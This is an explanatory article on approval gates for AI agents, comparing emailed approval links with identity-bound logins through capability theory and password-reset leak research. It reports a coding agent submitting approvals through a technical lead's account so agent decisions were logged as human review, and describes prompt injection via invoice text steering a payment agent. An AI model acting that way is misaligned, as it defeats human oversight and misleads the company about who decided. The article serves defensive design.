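# Approval Links and Verified Identity for Authorizing Consequential AI Agent Actions

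## What must an approval of an agent's action establish?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts by calling software tools. Its language model produces only text, but a surrounding program reads some of that text as tool calls. A tool call specifies a function and its arguments, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount, and the program runs the function. Agents use tool calls to send email, pay invoices, delete files, publish web pages and change who has access to a system.

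Mistakes in consequential actions can be expensive or impossible to undo, so developers often add an approval gate, a check that holds an agent's action until a person, called the approver, approves it. Holloran (2026) notes in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* that every agent framework now includes a gate and that a developer can switch it on with one line of code. That line makes the agent wait, but it doesn't establish who may answer or how anyone will later find out who did.

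### How a gate stops and restarts an agent

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent software, describes the usual sequence. The developer marks a tool as needing approval. When the model calls that tool, the software records an interruption instead of running it, then gives the application a list of the waiting calls and a saved copy of the run's state. The application approves or rejects each call, and the same run continues from the saved state.

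Saving the state matters because people are slow to answer. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that proposes a repair to a live system at 2 a.m. The on-call engineer sees the notification on a phone but wants to study the plan at a desk in the morning, and the server running the agent may well restart before then. If the approval gate stored its state only in memory, the restart would erase the request.

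The agent framework leaves it to the application to find the approver. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that the agent software returns the function's name and arguments, and that the application calling the agent must then get the person's answer and pass it back as true or false. One of Microsoft's code samples sets the value to true, with a comment marking where real input should go, and OpenAI's sample approves every waiting call in a loop. These are teaching examples and don't reflect badly on either company, but they show that the tool runs when the value is true, whether a finance director or a line of code supplied it.

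### Authentication, authorization and bearer tokens

Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who someone is, from authorization, which establishes whether an action is allowed. An intern who signs in with the right password has been authenticated but may still have no right to pay a supplier. A cinema usher who lets in anyone with a ticket, without asking for a name, is authorizing entry without authenticating anyone.

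A bearer token is a secret that, like a cinema ticket, works for whoever presents it, with no check of who that is. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition for OAuth, a protocol that many websites use to grant each other limited access. Under that definition, any party in possession of the token can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key.

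An approval link is a bearer token in the form of a web address. The address contains a secret, and anyone who opens it and confirms can approve the action. An identity-bound approval is accepted only after the system verifies who is giving it, for example through the company's login service, although it is not simple to establish what a login proves about an approval. An emailed link can be used for either kind. For example, Auth0, which sells login services, can email an approver a link to a browser page where they must authenticate before deciding, so the link only delivers the request.

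Bearer tokens are weak on accountability. *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, states that bearer tokens do not prove identity and that accountability depends on verifying both the identity and the permissions of whoever attempts a transaction. Some security researchers still think possession of a well-made token is a sounder basis for access than an identity check.

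### A $48,000 payment

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices. The agent asks to pay $48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week, and the gate holds the payment for the finance manager's approval.

The request may be ordinary, since suppliers do change banks. It may also be the last step of a business email compromise, a fraud in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business's email account to divert money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from this fraud at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. The agent could have taken the new account number from a genuine notice or a forged one, and the payment request would look the same either way.

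If the finance manager approves the payment and the money goes to a thief, the company will want answers to four questions. It would have been better to get those answers before sending the money.

1. Did a person approve, and not the agent?
2. Which person?
3. Which exact action did that person see?
4. Did that person have the authority to approve it, and did the system use the approval only once?

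An approval must establish that a person gave it, which is difficult when agents work through people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) documents this problem at Bashi AI, a London financial software startup where Manji is technical lead. The company required someone other than the author to approve each change to its main code. In two weeks of October 2026, all 263 changes that Manji counted had such an approval. For 71 of them, or 27%, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through Manji's own account, and the code-hosting platform recorded each as an ordinary approval by the technical lead. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agents, without recording which. Nobody can now tell which of the 71 changes a person approved. For a control meant to guarantee review by a second person, that is nearly as bad as having no human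 approval.

One remedy is to give agents their own identities, so that an agent's act never appears under a person's name. Fisher and Galluzzo argue for this, but the details are unsettled. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invites public comment on how companies might identify agents and what would count as strong authentication for an agent.

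An approval must establish who gave it, but a name in a log can rest on very different evidence. A record that the finance manager signed in and approved is stronger than a record that somebody used the link sent to the finance manager's address. An assistant who reads the manager's mail could have used that link, and so could a colleague who was forwarded the message. The difference usually doesn't matter, but it does when a payment never reaches the supplier's real bank account and the finance manager denies having approved anything.

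The approval screen determines what the person saw. Many designs display the agent's own explanation of its action, but Holloran advises against relying on it because it comes from the same model the person is supposed to be checking. Holloran would display the actual function and arguments, plus a line describing the consequences, generated by the company's own code. A reviewer who reads "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" will catch the error at once. In the invoice case, the arguments alone aren't enough, because a payment function takes a payee, an account number and an amount, and none of these shows that the account number is a week old. Someone has to write code that looks up the date and displays it.

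The person approving an action must also read the screen. Holloran thinks a vague prompt that appears forty times a day is worse than no prompt, because it trains people to click without reading and leaves a record that a human signed off. Fisher and Galluzzo have the same worry, which they call consent fatigue. The action that runs must also be the one the person read. In lecture slides from UT Austin, the requirement is to bind the approval to the exact effect the operator evaluated, so that the system rejects the approval if any detail has since changed.

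An approval must also establish that the approver has the authority to permit the action. In Holloran's example, a customer support employee approves a $5,000 refund that they could not have issued by hand. The login and click are genuine, but the employee has used the approval gate to exercise a power the company never granted them. Holloran recommends checking permissions again at the moment of execution, because people may change jobs while a request sits in a queue. Each approval must also authorize only one execution. If a worker process crashes after sending the money but before recording the payment, or a timeout triggers a retry, the supplier can be paid twice and receive $96,000 on one approval. The system can prevent this by attaching each payment to the identifier of its tool call and refusing to run the same identifier twice.

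### Three ways to ask the finance manager

To build its gate, the company could email the finance manager an approval link. It could instead send the manager to a login page that requires a security key, a small device that holds a private key and signs a login challenge when touched. Or it could require two approvers to each sign in, known as dual control or the two-person rule.

| | Emailed approval link | Login with a security key | Two approvers who each sign in |
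|---|---|---|---|
| What releases the $48,000 | An unused, unexpired link and a click | A login and key touch from a listed approver, then a click | Logins and clicks from two different listed approvers |
| Did a person approve? | Uncertain if any software can read the mailbox | The touch points to a person at the device | Depends on how each of them signs in |
| Which person? | Whoever had the link; the log can name the address that received it | The holder of the account and key | The holders of both accounts |
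| Which exact action did they see? | Depends on the approval page | Depends on the approval page | Depends on both pages, and on both people reading them |
| Did they have authority? | The company decided when it chose the address | The system can check the person's role at that moment | The system can check both roles |
| Can the approval work twice? | Not if the system cancels the link after use | Not if the system cancels the request after use | Not if the system cancels the request after use |

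The choice of design mainly affects how well an approval establishes who approved, and has very little effect on what the approver saw. If a finance manager signs in with a security key and then approves a prompt that reads only "Pay supplier invoice?", the approval is strong proof of the manager's identity, but the prompt gave the manager almost no information about the payment.

An approval link is convenient because it works in seconds on a phone, even for people who have no account with the company. Requiring two approvers takes the most time. Companies that want this can buy it ready-made. Frontegg, for example, lets a customer choose approvers by role, such as finance or security, and set a minimum number who must agree before the agent's action proceeds.

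### Approval by link: AgentValet

AgentValet sells a service that sits between agents and the platforms they use, such as Slack, Gmail and the payment company Stripe. Its *Approval flow* describes what happens when an agent attempts an action that needs approval. AgentValet queues the original request and gives the agent a receipt. It notifies the account's owner and, if the owner has named delegates, emails each of them a link. The agent keeps checking for a result. If someone approves, AgentValet sends the stored request to the platform, so the agent never holds a permission that it could use for something else. A real strength of this design is that the invoice's amount and account number reach the platform as the agent submitted them, regardless of who clicked the link.

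The owner adds a delegate by pasting in an email address. According to AgentValet's *Delegate approval to a teammate*, the delegate needs no AgentValet account and may be an outside auditor or contractor. AgentValet's *Approve via magic link* tells delegates that they do not have to log in, because "the link itself is the authorisation." The link works once and expires after 24 hours, but the queued action expires after 10 minutes unless the customer sets another limit. A finance manager who opens the link after an hour-long meeting will therefore usually find that it no longer works. When a delegate approves an action, AgentValet records the decision in its audit log under that delegate's email address.

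AgentValet describes the link as something "only one person can use" and tells customers that forwarding the email is safe, because anyone who opens the link after the first click is told that the request has already been decided. The link works only once, but anyone who has the email can be the one to use it. If the finance manager forwards the email and a colleague clicks first, the documented design would still log the manager's address.

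The approval page shows the agent, the platform, the organisation and the scope, which is a category of permission such as posting chat messages. The email includes a one-paragraph summary, and the approver learns of the $48,000 and the new account number only if that summary mentions them. AgentValet also supports passkeys, which are cryptographic keys that a phone or laptop releases after a fingerprint or face check. AgentValet's *Approve from mobile* notes that someone with a stolen dashboard session could not use one. On the link page, delegates who have registered a passkey can use either it or the ordinary buttons.

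Flero, like AgentValet, offers an approval page that anyone with the address can open without logging in. Its *Public approval links* recommends this page for customers signing off a quote or vendors confirming a delivery date, and Flero's normal procedure for approvers who already have an account.

### Approval by company account: Microsoft Foundry

*Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) explains how to build an approval gate on Microsoft Foundry Agent Service, a cloud service for running agents. The gate checks the approver's company account through Entra ID, Microsoft's login and directory service. According to Bertram, a real gate must pass three tests. The run stops before the tool executes and stays stopped through restarts, the decision belongs to a named person with an Entra ID identity, and a record exists of what that person saw. Bertram criticizes some of what teams call human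 approval, such as one team's card in a chat channel that no workflow is waiting on and another's true-or-false field that the calling service fills in itself.

Foundry only stops the action. It has no approver role or built-in approval record, so the company's developers must write the code that decides whose account may approve a $48,000 payment and stores what the approver had on screen. This takes much more work than using AgentValet's link, but the resulting log entry is based on a login instead of the delivery of an email.

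The login can also be optional, because Foundry accepts shared access keys as well as company accounts. A key gives full access with no role restrictions. Bertram therefore has developers switch off key access before they build anything else, then test that an old key fails, because the service can keep accepting old keys for minutes and sometimes hours. Until it stops, the key works as a bearer token, and anyone who finds it can approve the payment.

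## Why do some security researchers trust possession of a token over a check of identity?

Anyone who finds Foundry's shared access key can use it, but one school of computer scientists, active since the 1960s, would worry far more that the key gives full access. They favor capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name one resource and grant a right to use it. In a capability system, a program can do what its tokens allow, and the system does not check whose program it is.

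### Columns and rows

Dennis and Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), a paper about computers that run many people's programs at once. In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object, such as a segment of memory, and records what the computation may do with it, such as read it or run it as a program. The computation refers to objects by their position on its list, so it cannot name anything that isn't on the list.

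One use Dennis and Van Horn had in mind was debugging. A program under test is probably faulty, so the debugging software runs it with a separate, shorter list of tokens. The software can copy entries from its own list and remove some of their rights, so that the test program can run a procedure but not read or change it. The software cannot pass on a right that it lacks. Security engineers use the term "attenuation" for passing on a token with fewer rights than one holds. People figure in the design mostly for billing, and Dennis and Van Horn define a "principal" as a person or group whom the system charges for resources.

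Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put capabilities and their main rival into one picture, the access matrix. It has a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted actions in each cell. A small one for the company with the $48,000 invoice might look like this:

| | Invoice inbox | Supplier bank details | Payments account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | read | pay |
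| Finance manager | read | read, change | pay |
| Sales clerk | read | | |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so designers store only the filled ones. They can store them by column, giving each resource an access control list of who may do what to it. The payments account would then have a list with two entries, the agent and the finance manager. Or they can store them by row, giving each user or program its own tokens. The agent would then hold three tokens.

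An access control list depends on the system knowing who is calling. In Lampson's model, the system adds the sender's number to every message, and the sender can't change it. A capability system doesn't need to identify the caller, because holding a genuine token is enough to authorize the request. Ordinary operating systems mix the two approaches. Unix checks a file's permissions when a program opens it, then gives the program a file descriptor, which Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, counts as a capability for that file.

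### The compiler that overwrote the bills

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident that convinced Hardy that capabilities were necessary. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file called STAT in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write in that directory.

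The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A customer gave BILL as the name of the debugging file. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system correctly identified the caller as the compiler, which had permission to write to BILL. Checking the customer's identity instead would have protected BILL, but it would also have blocked the compiler from writing to STAT, because the customer had no right to write to either file. The compiler had authority from both the operators and the customer, but no way to indicate whose authority it was using for a given request. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

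Hardy rejects the obvious patches. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse only the directory that holds BILL, since someone with proper access might want to use it. Refusing BILL by name would mean a new rule for every sensitive file added later. Tymshare's engineers did try letting the compiler declare whose authority it was using for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files needed protecting too. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

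With capabilities, the operators give the compiler a token for STAT, and the customer gives it a token for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A customer who can't write to BILL has no token for it, and so can't make the compiler write to it. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) quotes Hardy's motto, "don't separate designation from authority," which means that whatever identifies a file to a program should also grant permission to use it.

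Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that both copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the `cp` program two file names, so the program needs access to every file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open files to `cat`, which could do the copying with access to nothing else.

Confused deputies are also common on the web. According to *ACLs don't*, access control lists cannot decide correctly when a request involves more than two parties, and cross-site request forgery exploits this. In this attack, a hostile page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to a second site where the visitor has logged in, and the second site accepts it as the visitor's own. If an approval page relied on a login alone, the finance manager's browser could submit an approval that the manager never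 gave. An approval link is safer on this point because the request must include an unguessable secret, which the hostile page doesn't know.

### An agent that reads an invoice

The invoice agent closely matches Hardy's story. Suppose it holds one company credential that covers the mailbox, the supplier records and payments. An invoice arrives from outside with a new account number in its text. The agent calls the payment function with that number, and the payment service confirms that the credential belongs to the invoice agent, which is allowed to make payments. An outsider chose the account, but the agent used the company's authority to pay it, just as a customer chose BILL and the compiler used its own permission to open it. Stronger authentication of the agent would not help, because the payment service already identifies the agent correctly.

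Hardy's remedy depends on a program using each token for its proper purpose, which a compiler's code can do reliably but a language model may not. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy." The model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and nothing in it separates the company's instructions from the words of an invoice. If it holds one token for paying the supplier's usual account and another for paying anyone, a sentence in an invoice may lead it to use the wrong one. The company therefore has to withhold dangerous tokens from the agent, because labeling them well is not enough.

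David C relays a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent reading a supplier's invoice couldn't pay the supplier from the company's account, because the supplier couldn't do so itself. A capability designer might allow slightly more by giving the agent a single token that lets it pay only this supplier, at the account already on file, up to the amount of the purchase order.

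That token would keep the $48,000 out of a thief's account, but it would also delay payment to a supplier who really had changed banks. Someone must then check whether the change is genuine, which no arrangement of the agent's tokens can do.

### Three myths

In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro dispute three common beliefs about capabilities. The first is that lists and tokens are equivalent because both record the same matrix of access rights. They argue that the matrix shows rights at only one moment, and that the two systems differ in how rights change. Whoever maintains an access control list has to know the name of everyone who might belong on it, so in practice administrators use a stable set of user accounts. Every program a person starts then gets all of that person's rights. A capability system can give each running program separate tokens, so the company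 could start a new agent for every invoice, with rights to that invoice alone, without adding the agent to a list.

A second belief is that capability systems cannot achieve confinement, meaning that nobody can stop tokens from spreading. It goes back to Boebert's 1984 argument about a system with two levels of secrecy. A program at the lower level has a token for writing to a low-level file and saves the token in that file. A program at the upper level, which may read the file, picks up the token and can then write secrets where the lower level can read them. Miller and colleagues accept the argument for systems that treat tokens as ordinary data, but most capability systems keep tokens and data apart. In those systems, a program can pass a token only to a program it already holds a token for, so two programs with no chain of tokens between them can never share a right.

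The third belief, that nobody can take a capability back, is true only in the sense that the holder alone can give up a token. The issuer can still arrange for the token to stop working. For example, the company's accounts software could give the invoice agent temporary access to the payments service through a token that the software can later disable.

1. The accounts software creates two small linked objects, F and R. F forwards every message to R, and R forwards it to the payments service.
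2. The agent receives a token for F. The accounts software keeps the token for R.
3. The agent sends its requests to F, and they work exactly as if it had sent them to the payments service.
4. To end the access, the accounts software tells R to drop its pointer to the payments service. The agent still has a token for F, but F now leads nowhere.

This also cuts off any program to which the agent passed its token, because the agent only ever had F to share. Miller and colleagues trace the method to a 1974 thesis by Redell. The accounts software does have to set up F and R in advance, though. If it had given the agent a direct token for the payments service, it would have no R to switch off.

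### What kind of token is an approval link?

Miller and colleagues think the myths persist because people use the word "capability" for different things. Besides access control lists, they describe three models. One is just a row of the matrix. Another treats a capability as a key that its holder can copy and give to anyone. The last is the object capability, a reference that the system protects, as in the example with F and R. They argue that nearly all real capability systems use object capabilities, but concede that the second and third myths are true of copyable keys.

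An approval link is a copyable key. It is a string of characters, so anyone who can send a message can send the link. It does improve on a door key in some ways, as a few of the properties that Miller and colleagues use to compare the models show:

| | Copyable key | Object capability | Approval link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the token itself identify what it opens? | No, one can hold a key without knowing the door | Yes | Yes, the address leads to one request |
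| Must the user choose which token to use? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the issuer switch it off later? | No | Yes, with a forwarder | Yes, at the server |
| Does the system control whom the holder can pass it to? | No | Yes | No |

A link can be revoked because the server, like R, stands between the link and the payment. The server looks up the secret each time and can refuse it. Confinement fails because almost anyone can email a link to anyone else, and secret links leak in many ways.

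Capability researchers knew this and still favored links. *Web-key* (Close, 2008) proposed a standard form of secret https address so that web applications could share access with one another. A participant in a debate on a cryptography mailing list later complained that capabilities lacked real-world experience. In response, Frantz (*Do capabilities work?*, 2015) pointed to Dropbox, where people share files by sending unguessable addresses that recipients can open without a user ID.

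The same participant, Nico Williams, argued that an administrator can audit an access control list, while auditing tokens means inspecting the running state of entire systems. Arcieri (2015) replied in the same thread that Williams was attacking a straw man, a system with no confinement or revocation. That reply is fair for object capabilities, but an emailed link has no confinement, so Williams's complaint is valid for emailed links.

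### Did the demolition rely on chosen examples?

Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, was unimpressed by the whole case. In a thread on the same list, named *Capability Myths Demolished* after the paper, Gutmann (2015) wrote that carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice can demolish all sorts of myths. He had once read a paper arguing that X.509, a standard for digital certificates, could work if everybody used smart cards for everything. He thought the argument was valid but useless, because nobody could get the cards to everyone and make them use the cards correctly.

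Leichter (2015) praised the paper but gave an example of a kind it leaves out. Suppose only people who work in Area 51, the secret US air base, may open a certain file. Most organizations would take that to mean people who work there when they try to open it. A suitable access control list can check this at that moment. A capability system would have to give tokens to everyone on the base and keep adding and removing tokens as staff came and went, which Leichter thinks amounts to keeping a hidden list.

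Capability supporters have answers to both problems. Frantz wrote that the paper adds no extensions to the object-capability model, which working machines already used in the 1970s. One such system, KeyKOS, ran commercially on mainframes. Habitat Chronicles reports that some of its processes ran for years, surviving power failures and, in a few cases, replacement of the computer. This is decent evidence that the solutions work, but weaker evidence that ordinary companies can adopt them, because capabilities are incredibly hard to add to a system that began without them, as another post in *Do capabilities work?* (2015) concedes.

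After about a decade of trying to use capabilities in real systems, Meijer (2015) argued that access control lists look stronger than they are because they can express rules they can't enforce. The main example is a rule against delegation. A list can give the finance manager access to a file and deny it to the assistant, but the manager can still read the file aloud to the assistant or press a button because the assistant said to.

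Meijer's reply doesn't address Leichter's example, which matters more for approvals than for files. The rule "A current finance manager must approve any payment over $10,000" depends on the job the approver holds at the time of approval. If the company emails a link on Monday and the manager leaves on Tuesday, the link still works on Wednesday unless it has expired or someone has cancelled it. The server could check whether the manager's address still belongs to a manager, but that wouldn't show who has the link.

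### A token for acting and a token for approving

Hardy and other capability researchers wrote about how a program should hold authority while it acts. In the invoice case, that authority is whatever the agent presents to the payments service. The approval link instead goes to the finance manager, who uses it to answer yes or no, and the company keeps the answer as evidence that a responsible person decided.

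Ignoring the holder's identity is convenient when a program acts. If the payments service receives a genuine token for a single $48,000 payment to a supplier's stated account, the token's issuer authorized that payment, whichever program delivers the token. Identity does matter for an approval. The company picked the finance manager because the manager knows the suppliers and might phone one to ask about a new account number. A stranger with the link can also click the button, but that click gives the company no useful check on the payment.

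Some capability authors would rather not prompt the user at all. Habitat Chronicles, like Holloran, warns that people approve prompts without reading them, and it recommends inferring permission from what people already do. A user who picks a document in a file dialog has shown which file the word processor should open, so the operating system can grant access to that file without asking. The finance manager could likewise select an invoice and press "Pay," which would give the agent a token for that payment only. This works well when a person starts the task, but a company that leaves an agent to work through its invoices overnight has no such action from which to infer permission and must ask somebody afterwards.

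If the company must ask, only part of the case for easy delegation applies to approvals. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012), which draws on work by Stiegler and Karp, lists features that sharing between organizations needs. People should be able to share without waiting for the IT department, grant only the right permissions on the right items, and let the recipient share again. Sharing without waiting is as useful for approvals as for files.

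An approval link also has the advantage of granting narrower permissions than a login. Habitat Chronicles considers it almost universal for executive assistants to know their boss's password. An assistant who borrows the finance manager's password to approve one payment can also read the manager's mail and perhaps open the payroll files, whereas a forwarded link lets the assistant decide only that payment. Links therefore limit the damage if people are going to delegate regardless of policy.

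The argument fails when people share approval links. When a program passes on a payment token, the next program can make the same payment. But when a finance manager forwards an approval link, the colleague who receives it gets the power to approve but not the manager's knowledge of the supplier, and the company doesn't know that someone else made the decision.

Habitat Chronicles suggests a partial remedy in which people pass on an intermediary object that records who received the access and why. An approval page could have a "hand this to a colleague" button that cancels the manager's link and issues a new one in the colleague's name. This would work only if the manager used the button instead of forwarding the email, and the record would still show only who was meant to decide, not who did.

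The same essay argues that a company can't learn from an access control list who really has access, because people share their passwords. The essay says the list only shows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong, and that this is what one actually wants. Although the essay makes this point while criticizing identity checks, it is a fairly good argument for using them for approvals. A login can't stop the finance manager from letting an assistant press the button, but it gives the company a reason to ask that manager what happened to the $48,000.

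## How do secret links, such as password-reset links, end up in the wrong hands?

A finance manager may choose to forward an approval link, but links also leak without anyone choosing to share them, because browsers, mail systems and security products constantly copy web addresses and cannot identify which ones contain a secret. Researchers have studied these leaks mostly in other kinds of links, especially password-reset links, but approval links pass through the same systems and can leak in the same ways.

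### The W3C's advice

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, calls secret links capability URLs. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* presents the advice of the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a committee concerned with the web's overall design.

Sites use capability URLs mainly because the recipient needs no account and can easily pass the link on. Tennison gives the example of a meeting between several organisations, where the organiser doesn't know who should attend from each. The organiser can send the link to one contact per organisation and trust that person to share it with the right colleagues. Password resets use a link because a user who has forgotten their password can't log in. Emailing a link is also safer than emailing the password, because the site can make the user choose a new password when they open the link, and cancel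 the link after use.

The trouble is that web software doesn't treat addresses as sensitive. Tennison describes a surprising number of ways for one to escape:

| Who can get the address | How it reaches them |
|---|---|
| Someone nearby | They read it in the address bar, over a shoulder or during a presentation |
| Anyone with access to the browser history | The browser saves the address, and some services copy the history elsewhere |
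| Staff who can read the site's logs | Web servers record the addresses that people request |
| Another website | The page loads an image or script from that site, or the user follows a link to it, and the browser reports the page's address in the "Referer header" of its request |
| A company whose script runs on the page | The script can read the full address |
| A search engine | The user pastes the address with a stray space, and the browser searches for it |
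| The browser's maker | Some browsers send visited addresses to a central server to check for phishing |
| People who run mail systems | The email waits in a queue or sits in an unencrypted backup |

Tennison recommends a secret with at least 120 bits of randomness and, for emailed links, rapid expiry. A site can also issue a separate link to each person, so cancelling one doesn't cut off everybody else. To keep the secret out of the Referer header, the site can put it after a # sign, in the part of the address called the fragment, but scripts on the page can still read it there.

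These measures won't be enough for every use. In one of Tennison's scenarios, a reset link stops working after 15 minutes. That is fine for most sites, but if the account is valuable enough, an attacker might arrange to intercept the email and use the link before it expires.

### Mendelsohn's objection

Rees (2014) recalls that people in the TAG's discussions argued in 2009 and 2010 about whether a secret should ever go in a web address, without reaching agreement. The first public draft of the advice, which W3C published in February 2014, described the risk of exposure as "very high" and advised against making capability URLs the default choice.

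Noah Mendelsohn, who had taken part in the earlier argument, welcomed the draft's warnings and wanted them to be more prominent. In a message that Meijer (2014) quotes, Mendelsohn wrote that relying on a secret address is a gamble, though sometimes a reasonable one, because the web's design does not generally keep addresses secret. Mendelsohn feared that people would start to demand that browsers, proxies and logging software keep addresses confidential, which the standards had never required. Mendelsohn added that web addresses are plain text that ends up in server logs, so they lack the confinement of a strong capability system.

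Meijer replied that putting the secret in the URL fragment would remove the need for those demands. He wanted the TAG to stay neutral because passwords, cookies and identity checks also have security problems, and theirs look impossible to fix. But he conceded that a system built on secret addresses is inherently significantly less secure than one built on object capabilities. Rees thought the debate was pointless and wrote, "The ship has sailed." People were inventing new uses for secret links every day because the links are less trouble than accounts and passwords. He thought that telling people to stop would have no effect, but that explaining the risks might help.

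The final version is milder. It calls the risk "quite high" unless the site adds safeguards, and it drops the sentence about default choices. It also omits a short passage that would have been useful to anyone designing approval links. The draft says a stolen link is hard to detect because nothing distinguishes an illegitimate visit from a legitimate one, except perhaps an unexpected network address or browser.

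Rees was right about what people would do and Mendelsohn was right about the software, but Meijer's remedy, the fragment, solves only part of the problem. A fragment protects the address once a browser has opened it, but the email contains the whole address, including the fragment, so any program that reads the email has a working link. W3C's own website guidance, Studio 24's *URL strategy*, now tells authors to assume all addresses are public and refers anyone who needs a password-reset link to the TAG's advice.

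### From reset request to new password

A reset link lets whoever opens it choose a new password, so it is as valuable as the password itself. *The Password Reset MitM Attack* points out that, paradoxically, rules requiring strong and frequently changed passwords make people forget them more often and so reset them more often.

A password reset begins with a form where anyone can enter anyone's email address. If the reply differs for addresses that have no account, a stranger can use the form to find out who has one. The *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for web developers, recommends giving the same message after the same delay whether or not the account exists. The site should also limit requests per account, so that nobody can flood an inbox, and leave the account unchanged until someone returns with a valid token. In an approval system,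 the agent makes the request, and a similar limit would stop a faulty agent from flooding the finance manager's inbox.

Next, the site generates the token. Some sites have computed it from something that isn't secret, such as the user's email address, so anyone who knows the formula can produce the same token. Y-Security's *Testing for Weak Password Change or Reset Functionalities* (2022) warns against this and against standard identifier formats that look random but may not be. Another mistake is to put an account number in the link beside the token without checking that the two belong together, because a token for one account may then reset the password of another. OWASP recommends generating tokens with a cryptographically secure random number generator and tying each one to a single user in the site's database. The site should store tokens as carefully as passwords, so that a thief who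 copies the database doesn't get a list of working links.

Some sites put the wrong site name in the reset link. Every browser request includes a Host header, which names the site being requested, and some programs copy that name into the link. But whoever sends the request controls the header, so an attacker could request a reset for someone else's account and put the name of their own server in the header. The real user would then receive a genuine email whose link sends a valid token to the attacker's server. A site can prevent this by writing its name into the code or checking the header against a list of trusted names.

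A site that emails a secret link depends on the security of a mailbox it doesn't control. In *The 2FA Illusion*, Wang, Arora and Reiter tested this risk at 50 major websites from August to October 2024. Of the 49 sites that allowed login with a single factor, such as a password, 44 gave full access to anyone who could read the account holder's email. Even when the user had turned on a second factor, such as a code from a phone app, 18 of 33 sites would reset the password for someone with access only to the mailbox, although that person might then need the second factor to log in. An AI agent with permission to read the mailbox has the same access as someone who breaks into it.

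Hoffman-Andrews (2014), of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed a partial defence in comments on the TAG's draft. Thieves who take over a mailbox often request reset links for the victim's other accounts. If every capability URL contained a standard marker, a mail provider that saw signs of a takeover could hold these links for a week while the owner regained control. The TAG considered adding a marker, but only as future work. The hold would also delay approval links, and few companies would want to delay a supplier's payment for a week because of a suspicious login.

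The reset page should keep the browser from sending the page's address in the Referer header. The site should accept the link only once and reject it after a suitable period. Hoffman-Andrews also asked that every outstanding reset link expire when the password or the account's email address changes. A user who clicks "forgot password" three times has three working links in the inbox, and using one should cancel the other two. Likewise, when an approval request goes to several delegates, the first decision should cancel everyone's link.

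Finally, OWASP recommends emailing users when their password changes. The email may alert the real user to a theft, though it can't undo one. A company could likewise notify the finance manager after every approval, preferably somewhere other than the mailbox that received the link. A manager who learned of an unfamiliar $48,000 approval within a minute might still be able to stop the payment.

### How hard is it to guess a link?

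Suppose a site has a million live links, each containing a secret of 128 random bits. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible secrets, and a guess succeeds if it matches any of the million. An attacker who makes a billion guesses a second for a day makes 8.64 × 10^13 guesses. The chance of at least one hit is therefore about

(8.64 × 10^13 × 10^6) ÷ (3.4 × 10^38) ≈ 2.5 × 10^-19,

or 2.5 in 10^19. An attacker who had kept this up since the Big Bang would have had roughly one chance in 800,000 of finding a single link.

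Few websites could answer a billion requests a second, so the table also gives results for a thousand. Every result is based on a million live links.

| Secret in the link | Possible values | A thousand guesses a second for a day | A billion guesses a second for a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five letters, ignoring case | 11.9 million | Finds every link in 3.3 hours | Finds every link in about a hundredth of a second |
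| 64 random bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1 chance in about 210,000 of a hit | Finds about five links |
| 120 random bits | 1.3 × 10^36 | 6.5 chances in 10^23 | 6.5 chances in 10^17 |
| 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.5 chances in 10^25 | 2.5 chances in 10^19 |

One-time codes have to be short enough to type, so their security depends on limiting attempts. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets ten tries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing it. That protects a single code well, but requests for new codes have to be limited too. If an attacker could trigger a new code every minute and try ten guesses at each, they could make 14,400 guesses in a day, with about a 1.4% chance of success. OWASP's limit on reset requests per account helps prevent this.

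A site can stop attackers from guessing a link by using a good random number generator and about 20 more characters in the address. Disclosure is much harder to prevent. Pulse Security's *Sensitive data in URLs* argues that developers should now ask what happens when a link ends up somewhere public, as well as whether anyone could guess it.

### Links sent by text message

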